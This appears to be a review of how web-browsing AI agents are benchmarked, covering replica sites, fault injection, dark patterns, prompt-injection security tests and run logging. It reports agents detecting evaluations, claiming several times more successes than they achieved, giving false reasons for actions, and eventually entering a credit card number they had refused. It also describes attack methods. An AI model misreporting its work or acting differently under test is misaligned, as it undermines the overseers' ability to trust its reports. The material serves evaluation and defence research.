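| Shortcoming | Example | Rule or recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No required website | An agent that fails on the recipe site can search elsewhere | The task names the site, and finishing on another one counts as a failure |
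| Ambiguous instructions | "Book" a hotel, when finding one is enough | Clearer wording |
| Fixed dates | More than 75 tasks with dates that have often passed | A script inserts dates relative to the day of the run |
| Dependence on the time of day | Locksmiths that are "open now" | A stated time, such as 10 a.m. |
| Very easy tasks (about 15%) | The world record for the men's 100 metres | Replacement by tasks that need browsing |
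| Different locations | ESPN's home page varies by country | Runs from an American address |
| CAPTCHAs and outages | Some teams count them as failures, others do not mention them | A person may solve a necessary CAPTCHA; retries only after outside faults |
| Different scoring methods | One team rechecked only runs that its judge had not passed | People score the runs |
| Subjective success | Is it enough to search for preprints, or must the agent present one? | Written success and failure criteria for each task |
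| Uneven changes to the task set | One team removed 55 "impossible" tasks, many of them merely difficult | Formal removal and recalculation of old scores |
| Thin reporting | Only a success rate | Completion times and videos or screenshots of every step |

Some of these practices raise scores. Browser Use had people review the runs that its automatic judge marked as failed or unknown, but not those marked as successful. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and the judge is wrong about one run in five. The reviewers restore all the successes the judge missed, but eight of the 40 failures still count as successes, so the published score is 68%. Another company, Skyvern, changed a task that asked for a five-star cookie recipe so that 4.5 stars were enough.

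Leaving out details of how an agent was run also makes scores impossible to compare. Of the 11 earlier results that Akkil and colleagues list, only three included the country where the agent ran, and only three included an explanation of how the developers handled CAPTCHAs.

The revised benchmark has 535 tasks, with 35 for each of 14 websites and 45 for search engines. Two researchers reviewed each task, and the annotators agreed in 95.9% of cases.

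Requiring agents to use a particular website makes runs more alike, but it also fails some agents that would have satisfied the user. Someone who wants a vegetarian lasagne recipe, for example, may not care which site it comes from. Akkil and colleagues defend the rule by pointing to companies that allow their staff to use only certain sites.

Akkil and colleagues rescored only one agent, Operator. It solved 68.6% of the revised tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported for the original benchmark. With 535 tasks, that 18-point gap is far too large to be chance. Operator's success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's website, and single tasks took between 29 seconds and almost 23 minutes.

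Its cause is less certain. The revised benchmark has harder tasks and stricter rules, and OpenAI had removed an unknown number of tasks and not explained its scoring. One agent's result also doesn't show whether how the agents rank would change. All five authors list an affiliation with Emergence AI, which makes the competing Agent-E. Their task files and scoring tool are public, so others can repeat the test.

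### Do scores on replicas predict scores on live websites?

No published study appears to have run the same web agents through the same tasks on both live websites and working replicas of them and correlated the results.

The closest comparison of replicas with live sites is a small experiment by Pan and colleagues with 40 tasks, but it used the saved pages of Mind2Web rather than working replicas. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with MindAct, a model trained on saved pages of this kind. On the saved pages, MindAct predicted 44.3% of steps correctly, GPT-4 28.4% and GPT-3.5 15.5%. On the live sites, MindAct fell to last place, reaching 25.5% of the checkpoints, compared with 41.1% for GPT-4 and 35.4% for GPT-3.5.

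GPT-4 stayed ahead of GPT-3.5 both offline and live, and only MindAct changed places, although Pan and colleagues describe the live order as the opposite of the offline one. The two percentages also measure different things, since the offline test required the exact recorded step and the live test allowed other routes. On the live sites, MindAct completed three full tasks and the other two models completed four each. The experiment is a good reason to distrust scores on saved pages, especially for a model trained on them, but it is not evidence about sites like those of WebArena.

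Comparing published scores from different benchmarks doesn't show much about how well a replica predicts performance on live sites, because the tasks and harnesses differ and the result depends on the evaluator. Xue and colleagues list results for a set of WebArena runs by Claude 3.7, of which people judged 55.1% successful. A rule-based evaluator passed only 30.8% of the same runs. On the live sites of Online-Mind2Web, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 56.3% with human judges. The replica looks like an excellent predictor if its human-judged score is used, but much too hard if the rule-based score is used.

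Builders of replicas usually check whether the copy works. On one set of sites, copies made by *WebAnything* passed 29 of 33 tests, and those made by VeriEnv, the cloning system by Chae and colleagues, passed 21. Someone other than the builder needs to run such checks, because the coding agents that built the *WebAnything* sites reported success in 219 of 229 cases, but independent verification found discrepancies in 39. Even a copy that passes every test may be easier for agents than the original because it has fewer products or no bot protection.

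Other fields have made the comparison that is missing for web agents. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents for robots, some simulations rebuilt from real surroundings predict well how robot control programs perform in reality. In *AgentSociety Challenge* (2025), a competition for agents that imitate users of web platforms and make recommendations, scores on simulated and real test data correlated at 0.97 in one track and 0.92 in the other. These agents did not operate a browser, so the figures cannot be applied to web agents.

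In the competition, scores on two separate sets of real data correlated at only 0.73 and 0.58. Two live tests of web agents might also give different results, so researchers would have to repeat the live test to find out how much of the difference between live and replica scores is noise. Repeating it can be expensive. One pass through the 300 live tasks cost between $171 and $1,610 for the ten best results on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

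The study would also have to test separately whether the replica preserves the agents' ranking and whether it preserves their scores. If every agent scored 20 points higher on the replica than on the live site, the replica would still identify the best agent but would underestimate how often it fails on the live site.

Researchers could correct the level with a method from robotics, which combines many simulated runs with a few paired real ones. In a simple version, an agent attempts $N$ tasks on replicas and a smaller sample of $n$ tasks on both the replica and the live site. Let $r$ be 1 for a success on the replica and 0 for a failure, and let $l$ be the same for the live site. The estimated live success rate is

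$$\hat{p}_{\text{live}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (l_k - r_k)$$

If the agent solves 70% of 1,000 replica tasks, and the same 100 tasks run in both places yield 72 successes on the replica and 50 on the live site, the replica overstates success by 22 percentage points. The estimated live success rate is therefore 70 − 22 = 48%. The method reduces the number of live runs needed only if the agent tends to succeed at the same tasks in both places. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a robotics experiment in which simulated and real success were only weakly linked, and the simulated runs added no precision to the estimate.

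For web agents, the paired tasks would mostly have to be read tasks, because write tasks on a live site would result in real purchases, posts or bookings. But replicas are most useful for write tasks, and a correction measured on hotel searches may not hold for hotel bookings. Intercepting the last request would narrow this gap, since the agent could go through the live form up to the final click.

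### Agents that recognise a test

A replica could also give misleading results if the agent realises the site is not real and acts differently because of it. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, measures in two ways whether models recognize that they are being tested. For unprompted awareness, a language model searches the records of test runs for signs that the tested model mentioned being in a test, and people check what it finds. For prompted awareness, the researchers ask the model to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The first measure misses models that notice the test but don't mention it. The second shows whether a model can recognize a test when asked, which it may not do unprompted in the middle of a purchase.

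*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it examined distinguishes between evaluation and deployment in some of its layers. A model can therefore represent this distinction without writing anything about it. The finding does not establish that the distinction changes the model's behavior.

An experiment with agents that look after a simulated human habitat comes closer to a web agent's situation. In early runs for *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents inferred from placeholder names that they were in a simulation, and one identified the simulation software from its sensor names. The researchers added realistic equipment names and made the simulated clock advance with every action. In the 672 runs they then analysed, only three reports contained the word "simulation" or a related one, and none claimed that the habitat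 was simulated. The paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee that the agents believed the habitat was real. They may only have stopped writing about it.

In one case from the same paper, recognising a test seems to have affected the outcome. An agent opened files outside its workspace, found that they labelled an attack as test material, and refused to go along with the attack. A tester who saw only the refusal might have credited the agent with good judgement.

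Test websites offer similar clues. The mock sites by Emelyanov and colleagues have neutral addresses and no brand names, which may make them look like a test. People, at least, can often recognise a copy. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) asked seven people to compare real mobile apps with simulated ones and let them answer "undecided". When they did decide, they were right 81% of the time for screenshots and 85% for recordings of the app in use. They could clearly tell some of the copies from the real apps, although the paper presents the results as evidence of realism because many answers were "undecided".

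Using a live website removes the clues in the site but not those in the task. For example, few real users ask in one sentence for a vegetarian lasagne recipe from a named website that includes zucchini and has at least four stars. The AI Security Institute collected records of real use partly to separate the two kinds of clue.

None of these studies compares how the same web agent behaves on a site it takes to be real and on one it takes to be a test. An experimenter could do this with two versions of one replica, one with a neutral address and placeholder names and the other with a plausible brand and a customer history. The comparison would have to cover the agent's actions, such as how often it presses "Buy" without checking the total, as well as what it writes.

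## Adding faults, deceptive design and attacks to test websites

Real websites sometimes time out, hide the button that declines an offer or contain text written to take control of an agent. Most replicas do none of this, and on a live website the experimenter cannot choose when it happens. She can introduce these problems deliberately with an intervention, which changes one thing about the website or the network while keeping the task, the agent and the starting state the same. She then compares the success rates with and without the change.

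In the sneaker task, for example, she could run the shop once as usual and once with a server error on the first product page. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the agent solves task $i$ on the undisturbed site and 0 if it fails, and let $d_i$ be the same for the disturbed site. The average drop over $N$ tasks is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - d_i)$$

Both runs use the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty cancel out. The scores can still differ by chance, since an agent can fail at a task it solved before. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, then 57 when the experimenter repeats the undisturbed run, and 52 with the server error. The 8-point drop is weaker evidence that the error hurt the agent, because the scores differed by 3 points without any fault.

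### Faults added by a network proxy

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) adds faults to existing benchmarks using a proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the website and passes on their messages. Encryption normally prevents anyone in between from reading or changing web traffic, so the proxy keeps two encrypted connections, one to the agent's browser and one to the website. The browser accepts this because the experimenter has installed the proxy's certificate on the machine. The proxy can then decrypt a page, replace it with an error message and encrypt the result.

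The experimenter chooses the type of fault and when it occurs, such as on the first visit to a certain page, on every third visit or at random. The method requires no changes to the agent or the benchmark, so it also works on live websites and closed-source benchmarks.

Kara and colleagues tested three faults. For a network error, the proxy waited ten seconds and then showed an error page. For a server error, it showed the standard message with code 500. For a JavaScript fault, it held back the page's scripts for ten seconds, so the page appeared but some of its buttons or images were broken. A person would refresh the page in all three cases, and Kara and colleagues expected the agents to do the same. They ran a different agent on each benchmark, and every agent used GPT-4o, an outdated model.

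| Benchmark | Tasks | No fault | Network error | Server error | Network error, with advice to refresh | Server error, with advice to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 660 | 12.4% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 112 | 17.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 643 | 42% | 2% | 30% | 41% | 41% |

When the proxy ran without injecting faults, the agents succeeded about as often as they did without it, although runs took roughly 10% longer.

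The drops can look large or small depending on whether they are measured in percentage points or in relative terms. Network errors lowered the agent's success rate by 8.7 percentage points on WebArena and 40 on WebVoyager, which are relative losses of 70% and 95%. The agent solved only 12.4% of the WebArena tasks without these errors, so it could not lose many points. But relative losses can look dramatic when they rest on few tasks. On REAL, a loss of 73% means that the agent solved 5 tasks instead of 19.

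Many failures happened because the agent gave up. On WebArena, it took 12.6 steps per task without faults but only 3.2 with network errors, because it often reported the task as infeasible straight away. Kara and colleagues then added a short instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error. This brought the WebVoyager agent back to 41%, so the missing instruction, rather than an inability to recover, caused nearly all of its loss. On REAL, the same instruction did not help with network errors. The agent continued for 19 steps, up from 6, but solved 4 tasks, down from 5.

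The WebVoyager agent coped well with server errors even without the advice. Its harness sends it to Google when a page fails, and it continued from there. Going to Google may be sensible, but many WebVoyager tasks require hardly any browsing, so the agent may have succeeded because it did not need the broken website.

The same JavaScript fault can affect agents differently depending on the website and the software that controls the browser. WebVoyager's live sites load so many scripts that delaying five of them per task had no harmful effect, and success rose by 2%. WebArena and REAL load fewer scripts, so each delay disrupted more of the page. Agents that controlled the browser with Playwright did notably worse once delays exceeded five seconds, while the one that used Selenium did worse only beyond 30 seconds. Two laboratories that both report a ten-second delay may therefore have tested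 quite different conditions.

A proxy also cannot change the rules or data on the website's server. This limits the faults it can imitate and can create an unintended trap. If the proxy lets a "place order" request through and replaces only the reply, the shop records the order but the agent sees an error. An agent that follows the advice to refresh might then order a second pair of sneakers. Real shops can fail this way too, so this would be a useful test, but only if the evaluator counts the orders rather than checking that a matching one exists.

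In the journal version of *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026) also used the faults for training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on runs in which an agent recovered from a failure. Its recovery rate rose by a relative 88.9%, which could mean a rise from 9% to 17% or from 45% to 85%. Developers can therefore train for a published set of faults, but a higher score afterwards may not carry over to other faults.

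### Changes to the website itself

An experimenter who controls a website's code can change how the site works as well as whether it loads. For example, Yuan and colleagues added pop-ups to WebForge, and Emelyanov and colleagues rerun the same task with a different version of one control, such as a date picker. An experimenter can also test a particular skill, for instance by removing the usual menu entry to see whether an agent looks for another route.

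StressWeb, the benchmark by Bai and colleagues, groups its changes by whether they affect how the agent perceives the page, which action it should choose, or whether that action takes effect. People checked and corrected its ten generated websites. Eight models each attempted all 149 tasks under one clean and six disturbed conditions. The pass rate on intermediate checks, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field, averaged 53.9% on the clean sites.

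| Disturbance | What changes on the site | Average drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Cluttered code | Hidden, redundant or broken-up elements in the DOM | 4.0 |
| Failed actions | Clicks and typed text fail at random, with a probability of 35% | 7.7 |
| Distorted layout | Text changes size; elements rotate or move | 8.1 |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 10.9 |
| Double-clicks, with a notice | Some controls need two clicks, and the page says so | 22.6 |
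| Double-clicks, without a notice | The same, but the agent has to find out for itself | 27.7 |

Surprisingly, agents lost fewer than 8 points when about a third of their actions failed, but more than 20 when some controls required a double-click. An agent can repeat a failed click, but if it keeps single-clicking a control that needs a double-click, it stays stuck for the rest of the run. Without the notice, the models took 91 steps on average, compared with 62 on the clean sites, so the limit of 100 steps may explain some of the drop. Human testers, who were computer science graduate students, passed every check under every condition and needed fewer than eight steps with either version of the double-click rule.

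Agents also misjudged their own results. Under the disturbances, they claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved.

The average drop across all six disturbances is 13.5 points, but it is 7.7 without the two double-click conditions. Those two conditions contribute most to the overall result, even though web pages rarely require double-clicks. A single "robustness score" would therefore depend largely on which disturbances the builders included, so it matters how realistic those disturbances are.

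The WAREX proxy changes the pages that an agent receives, so Bai and colleagues are mistaken in describing WAREX as a tool that analyses results afterwards and cannot change the environment. The difference between StressWeb and WAREX is that StressWeb can alter a site's rules, while WAREX can be added to sites that somebody else built.

### Deceptive design on live pages

Many commercial websites try to steer their visitors. A shop may pre-tick the box for an insurance plan, or label the two buttons on an offer so confusingly that a customer accepts by accident. Researchers call such designs "dark patterns". They are a problem for agents even if nobody designed them for agents, because an agent that buys the right sneakers but also signs up for an unwanted subscription has not done what its user asked.

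*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) adds dark patterns to live websites with a browser extension, a small program that can change a page after it loads. For each dark pattern, the extension has one function that identifies a suitable page, another that inserts the design, and a third that records how the agent responded. The changes appear only in the experimenter's browser, so other customers never see them. But the agent is still using the real shop, and the extension does nothing to stop it from placing a real order.

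A language model wrote the code for each insertion, and at least one researcher checked and corrected it, which could take about 30 minutes. The benchmark has 123 insertions of nine types and 313 tasks on 55 websites. Guo and colleagues tested five agents and 29 people, and told the people only that they were taking part in a simulated shopping study. Afterwards, 25 of the 29 said they had believed the inserted designs came from the websites, which is good evidence that the insertions were realistic, at least to human visitors.

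People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns that they responded to, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. A statistical test showed no overall difference, but 29 mostly young and well-educated people are too few to establish that agents and humans are equally easy to mislead. The type of design mattered far more. People and agents together almost always declined an offer whose "accept" button was more prominent (99%) and usually ignored fake signs of popularity (93%) and attempts to make them feel guilty (90%). They avoided confusing wording in 45% of cases and preselected options in 29%. They opened the text that contained a hidden fee in only 11% of cases.

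Some differences between agents came from what their harnesses showed them. The two agents that worked only from screenshots avoided 65.5% of the advertising pop-ups, while the three versions of the Browser Use agent, which also received a list of the page's elements, avoided at least 93%. The list included the close button, which was hard to see in the screenshots. The screenshot agents did better with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, avoiding 83.9% of them, while the Browser Use versions avoided between 45.2% and 69.0%. Browser Use had marked the fake button with a box that left out the small word "Advertisement" above it.

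These figures are avoidance rates rather than drops, because Guo and colleagues did not report a comparison with the same tasks without the dark patterns. For a hidden fee, an agent fails if it never clicks on the text that reveals the fee, but it might also have ignored a fee in plain view. A second version of the page that shows the fee openly would separate the effect of hiding it from the agent's general tendency to ignore fees. Even then, the comparison would not be fully controlled, since the live shop may have dark patterns of its own.

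On REAL, Kara and colleagues tested a cruder deception, a pop-up that promised free bitcoin and led to an unrelated website. GPT-4o clicked on it in 109 of 112 tasks, and the best of the three models, Qwen2.5-VL, clicked on it in 97. In one task, an agent then kept searching for a laptop on the wrong site. Kara and colleagues wanted the agent to report at once that the task was infeasible. This suggests that the agent could not easily close the pop-up and continue, so the test is harsher than most advertising on real websites.

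### Separating resistance from inability

A security test gives the agent an opportunity to cause harm. In some tests, the user makes a harmful request. In others, the user's request is harmless but the website contains misleading content, such as a prompt injection (text written to look like an instruction to the agent) or a deceptive design that asks for private data.

*SecureWebArena* (2026) is a large collection of this kind for agents whose models can process images. It has six web environments and 2,970 trajectories, or step-by-step records of runs. In such tests, an agent that does not carry out the harmful act may have resisted the attack or been unable to operate the page, and a larger collection does not by itself make it clear which happened.

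*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with WebTrap Farm, the successor to WebTrap Park. Every attack task has a harmless counterpart that needs the same kind of interaction. If the attack tries to make the agent download a malicious file, the harmless version removes the malicious content but keeps the download. If the attack task is a user's request for a biased forum post, the harmless version is a request for a positive post on the same forum.

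Suppose an agent commits the unsafe act in 20 of 100 attack tasks and can complete only 50 of their harmless partners, including the partners of all 20 attacks that succeeded. In the other 50 attack tasks, the agent could not have done the harm if it had tried, so those tasks don't measure its resistance. Of the 50 attacks that do, it resisted 30, or 60%. Counting all 100 tasks would give 80%.

In general, let $A$ be the number of successful attacks and $D$ the number of tasks in which the attack fails but the agent completes the harmless partner. Wu and colleagues define

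$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{A}{A+D}, \qquad \text{defence success rate} = \frac{D}{A+D}$$

and leave out the tasks in which the agent fails at both. The attack success rate in the example is therefore 20 out of 50, or 40%. A successful attack always counts, even if the agent fails at the harmless partner. If only 15 of the 20 successful attacks had partners among the 50 that the agent completed, $D$ would be 35 and the attack success rate 20 out of 55, or 36%.

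Pairing each attack task with a harmless one removes a large error, but others remain. The harmless task asks directly for the download, whereas in the attack task the agent has to come across the trap while doing something else. An agent that can complete the harmless task counts as having defended itself even if it never reached the trap or carried on without noticing the attack. An agent so cautious that it refuses the harmless task as well counts as incapable.

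The calibrated rate also differs from the overall rate of harm, which a user might want to know. In the example, someone who deploys the agent faces 20 harmful acts per 100 attacks, whatever the reason the other 80 attacks caused no harm. The calibrated rate is better for judging the agent's defences, and it gives an early warning of what could happen once the agent becomes more capable.

### What WebTrap Farm found

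WebTrap Farm has 505 attack tasks: 160 harmful requests by users, 158 prompt injections and 187 deceptive designs. The harmful requests cover bias, misinformation, cybercrime, other illegal activity and abuse. The websites are designed to make the agent disclose private information, download a malicious file or grant a permission such as camera access. Wu and colleagues included only methods that at least two earlier studies had found to work, and ran everything on their own websites.

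They combined six open-source harnesses with seven models, and also tested two commercial agents with the models supplied for them. Scripts in the test pages recorded what the agents did, so the measurements did not depend on the agents' own logs. The overall attack success rate for the open-source harnesses was 32.55%. The table gives each harness's rate, averaged over the seven models.

| Harness or agent | Harmful requests | Prompt injection | Deceptive design | Overall |
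|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 25.0% | 49.4% | 54.4% | 42.3% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 43.5% | 39.8% | 42.8% | 42.0% |
| Browser Use, with images | 21.2% | 40.6% | 36.2% | 34.1% |
| Browser Use, text only | 25.9% | 35.4% | 37.1% | 33.8% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 32.8% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 21.8% |
| Agent-E | 8.5% | 25.2% | 23.0% | 20.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | 9.6% | 16.7% | 22.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemini Computer Use | 1.5% | 14.3% | 25.5% | 15.1% |

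The commercial agents had the lowest overall rates, but each ran with only one model, so the test cannot separate the harness's effect from the model's. It can separate these effects for the open-source harnesses. With GPT-4o as the model, Agent-E resisted 83.8% of the attacks and Skyvern 2.0 resisted only 42.9%.

Wu and colleagues estimated the two influences with a logistic regression, a model for outcomes that either happen or do not. In simplified notation, the probability $p$ of a given outcome depends on harness $h$, model $m$, attack category $c$ and task $t$:

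$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + H_h + M_m + I_{hm} + C_c + u_t$$

The term $u_t$ allows some tasks to be harder than others for every agent. The interaction term $I_{hm}$ allows a model to do better or worse in a particular harness than their separate effects would suggest. The harness, the model and their interaction all had significant effects, with $p$-values below $10^{-45}$.

Such tiny $p$-values rule out chance, but they do not measure an effect's size, and with thousands of runs even a small effect can be significant. The 41-point gap between Agent-E and Skyvern 2.0 is better evidence that the harness matters in practice. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model overall, at 77.1%, but inside Agent-E it resisted 75.2% of the attacks, fewer than GPT-4o or the larger Qwen model. Because of this interaction, a safety score for a model alone may not hold once a developer puts the model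 into a different harness.

More capable harnesses were not necessarily safer. Skyvern 2.0 could handle 85% of the tasks, the most of any harness, and Agent-E could handle 61%, so their rates are based on different sets of tasks. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the regression, counting the excluded tasks in the most extreme ways, and all three effects remained significant.

In attacks labelled "naive", the page contains a suspicious element, such as a credit card field in a form for choosing university courses, but no text that tells or persuades the agent to use it. SeeAct committed the unsafe act in 50.0% of the naive versions of prompt injection and in 49.4% of the versions with injected text. For deceptive design, the text-only version of Browser Use did so in 41.3% of the naive cases and 36.3% of the cases with added text. In these two comparisons, the suspicious element alone often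 led to the unsafe act, and the added text did not make it more likely.

Calling all of these cases "successful attacks" is therefore misleading. Wu and colleagues suggest that an obvious phrase, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions, sometimes triggers a model's safety training, while an unexplained card field does not. Benchmarks should include a version of each page without the attack text. Otherwise, a developer might spend months filtering out injected instructions when the agent's real weakness is that it fills in every field it finds.

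Wu and colleagues also kept the websites fixed and changed one part of the harness. Agent-E passes instructions from one language model to another, and its planner did not originally see the user's request. When they gave it the request, the planner stopped 43.6% of the remaining web-based attacks, up from 19.4%. When they removed cautionary advice from the prompt of the Browser Use version with images, the share of harmful user requests stopped at the planning stage fell from 73.9% to 43.5%. Showing Agent-E every element on the page, instead of a filtered selection, lowered the share of attacks stopped at that stage by 6 percentage points, but with only 100 sampled tasks, this difference could easily be chance.

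Faults and attacks may need to be tested together, as one failure of Skyvern 1.0 shows. The agent was filling in a job application that asked for a credit card number at the end. It recognised the field as risky and refused to fill it in. But it did not notice that the form had gone through, so it started again, and after several attempts it entered the number. A security test might miss this weakness if the site always clearly confirmed submissions. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly apply disturbances one at a time, although several can occur at once on a real site.

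### How often the disturbances occur in practice

An intervention measures what happens if a disturbance occurs. To predict how often an agent will fail in everyday use, one also needs to know how often the disturbance occurs. If a share $w_j$ of real tasks involves disturbance $j$, the agent succeeds at a rate of $S_j$ on those tasks, and $S_0$ is its success rate on the rest, then

$$S_{\text{real}} = \Bigl(1-\sum_j w_j\Bigr) S_0 + \sum_j w_j S_j$$

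This assumes that no task has more than one disturbance. Network errors cut success on WebArena from 12.4% to 3.7%. Such errors would lower the overall success rate by less than 0.2 percentage points if they affected 2% of real tasks, and by more than 4 points if they affected half.

None of these studies measures how common its disturbances are on real websites. Kara and colleagues chose faults that earlier research had found to be common, but that research dates from 2005 to 2011, and they did not try to reproduce its frequencies. Bai and colleagues made 35% of actions fail as a moderate level of stress, which is surely far more than a user would tolerate from a shop. Guo and colleagues placed a dark pattern on the route to completing every task. High rates help researchers find weaknesses with few runs, but the resulting scores do not predict how agents will perform on real websites. Benchmark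 developers can make the scores more useful by publishing separate results for each disturbance at each rate. A company that knows how often its suppliers' websites fail could then calculate an average for its own case.

Even accurate frequencies would not be enough for attacks, because attackers can choose the method that works best and change it when developers respond. Skyvern 1.0 has an overall attack success rate of 21.8%, but the rate is 8.0% for prompt injections and 24.0% for deceptive designs, so someone who wants to exploit it through a website would choose deceptive designs. Attackers can also try again. If an attack works 15% of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%.

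WebTrap Farm uses only attack methods that two earlier studies had confirmed. This makes its attacks credible, but it also means that developers have had time to prepare for them. The reviewers who accepted *Harness Matters* for a security conference were also concerned that a fixed set of attacks quickly goes out of date. Wu and colleagues designed the system so that others can add new attacks, each with its harmless partner. Until somebody does, a low attack success rate is evidence of resistance to the attacks in the set, but much weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker who has read the paper.

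## What is recorded during a run, and from where

An experimenter can record a run in the agent's harness, in the browser, in the page or on the website's server, and what she can learn depends on which she chooses. For example, when Skyvern 1.0 gave a website a credit card number after first refusing to enter it, the website would have stored the number but not the refusal.

### One checkout seen from four positions

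Suppose a user asks an agent to order one pair of sneakers and send it to his office. The shop has two saved addresses, with the home address preselected. The agent tries to select the office address, but its click lands just below the button. It then presses "Place order", sees no response for three seconds and presses again. It reports that one pair is on its way to the office, but the shop has two orders, both addressed to the user's home.

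The agent's log contains the instruction, the page descriptions that the model received, its stated reasoning and its actions. Here it would include the intention to choose the office address and two clicks on the order button. Only this log gives evidence of why the agent acted as it did, but it does not prove that a click hit its target. *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, by Chung, Byun and colleagues, describes a run in which Fara, a small web agent from Microsoft, meant to upvote an answer on a coding forum but clicked on a block of code. The stated reasoning can also be false. When ByteDance's agent UI-TARS put a dress in the basket, its stated reason was that the dress had a two-year warranty, but the agent had never scrolled down to the warranty information.

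The browser can supply screenshots, the page structure and a network trace, which lists the messages between browser and website. A screenshot taken after the missed click would show the home address still selected. The network trace would contain two order requests, but the confirmation page might display only the second order number, so someone who looked only at the screenshots could miss the first order. The page structure can also mislead, because it includes text outside the visible part of the page, which an agent working from screenshots never received.

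A script in the page can emit an event whenever a visitor changes a field or presses a button. The event identifies what the agent clicked, even when the agent's log lists only a pair of coordinates. In the sneaker example, the script would record two presses of the order button and no change of address. WebTrap Farm and the mock sites by Emelyanov and colleagues record events this way. However, the builder has to define each event in advance, and an event for pressing "Place order" does not prove that the server accepted the order.

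The server's database contains both orders and their addresses. It is the strongest evidence of what the agent changed, and in Zoo it covers several connected services. But it does not show why there are two orders, and it may not record actions that only read information. If the task had been to look up a price, the database could be the same whether the agent looked it up or guessed. After a failed reset, an order left over from an earlier run can also be mistaken for one the agent placed in the current run.

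### What remains visible with closed commercial agents

A company that sells an agent can withhold the agent's reasoning or show only a summary. Whether the experimenter can record the browser depends on who runs it. Chung and colleagues tested OpenAI's computer-use agent with GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's API. They ran the browser themselves, sent the agent screenshots and carried out the clicks it returned, so they could have saved everything that passed through the browser.

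If the company runs the browser on its own servers, an outside experimenter would normally have no access to the page structure or the network trace. She could still collect page events and server records on a replica, because they come from the website. On a live website she controls neither the page nor the server, so when a closed agent uses the company's browser there, she sees little more than what the company chooses to show. These limits follow from who controls each part, and individual products may allow more.

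### What a network trace contains

Browsers can save a network trace in the HTTP Archive (HAR) format. Each entry holds a request and the website's response: the web address, the method, headers, cookies, any data sent, a status code and the timing. The method GET usually fetches something and POST usually sends data to be processed. A status of 200 means that the server handled the request normally. In simplified form, part of the sneaker trace might look like this:

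| Time | Method | Page requested | Data sent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | GET | /checkout | none | 200 |
| 14.2 s | POST | /order | one pair, home address | 200 |
| 17.2 s | POST | /order | one pair, home address | 200 |

ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes a revised version of WebArena that scores runs from two files, a HAR trace and a structured answer from the agent. If the task is to open the to-do list on the software development site, the evaluator checks the trace for a request to that page. If the task is to count orders per month, it compares the numbers in the answer with the correct ones. Because the evaluator reads only the saved files, the website can be switched off before scoring, and errors found later in the scoring code can be corrected and every old run rescored without paying for the model again.

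Replaying a trace is also fast. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 7 seconds to execute WebArena-Verified tasks live and 6 milliseconds to replay them.

A trace can support a new scoring rule only if it contains the evidence that the rule requires. The evaluator in WebArena-Verified uses the URL, method and status of each request. Those three fields would reveal the duplicate sneaker order but not the wrong delivery address, which is in the data sent. A request can also return a status of 200 when the page reports a declined card. On sites that keep their state in the browser, such as WebForge and REAL, placing an order may not create any request. A trace also can't be used to test a different agent, which might open pages that the first one never requested.

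Scoring old runs again can introduce new errors. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) rescored saved runs from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The program failed to recognise the type of agent in four files and rebuilt the test environment without some of the tools it needed. The scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points, but the program printed them as ordinary results. ServiceNow stores checksums of the scoring code and task data with each result. These short codes change if a file changes, so they identify the version used, but they don't show whether the scoring code reads old files correctly.

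### WebStep: every step as a change of state

Chung and colleagues built WebStep to record what each action means. It has 1,800 task instances, 180 on each of ten self-hosted websites, including a shop, a mailbox and a housing site. The agent sees an ordinary page. Behind the page is a formal model of the site,

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, \rho_0)$$

with states $\mathcal{S}$, actions $\mathcal{A}$, a deterministic transition function $T$ and a starting configuration $\rho_0$. The actions are meaningful steps, such as "open product" or "place order", rather than single clicks. Each state combines the current position in the interface, including any search terms and filters, with the information that the site has revealed so far.

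When the agent clicks on a filter, the page passes the action to the model. The model computes the next state, and the site redraws the page from it. The benchmark saves the sequence

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T), \qquad s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

so nobody has to work out afterwards what a click at certain coordinates did.

Each task has exactly one correct item. Decoys look the same in the search results and differ only on their detail pages, for example in the warranty. WebStep counts the correct item as found if its detail page was the last one the agent opened before its first final action, such as adding an item to the basket. It then measures how often the agent finished the task after finding the item.

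The table gives the overall result that Chung and colleagues published, then the figure calculated from their separate results for the ten sites. All values are percentages.

| Agent | Success | Right item found | Finished after finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 31 / 22 | 44 / 41 | 56 / 54 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 32 / 26 | 44 / 41 | 56 / 65 |
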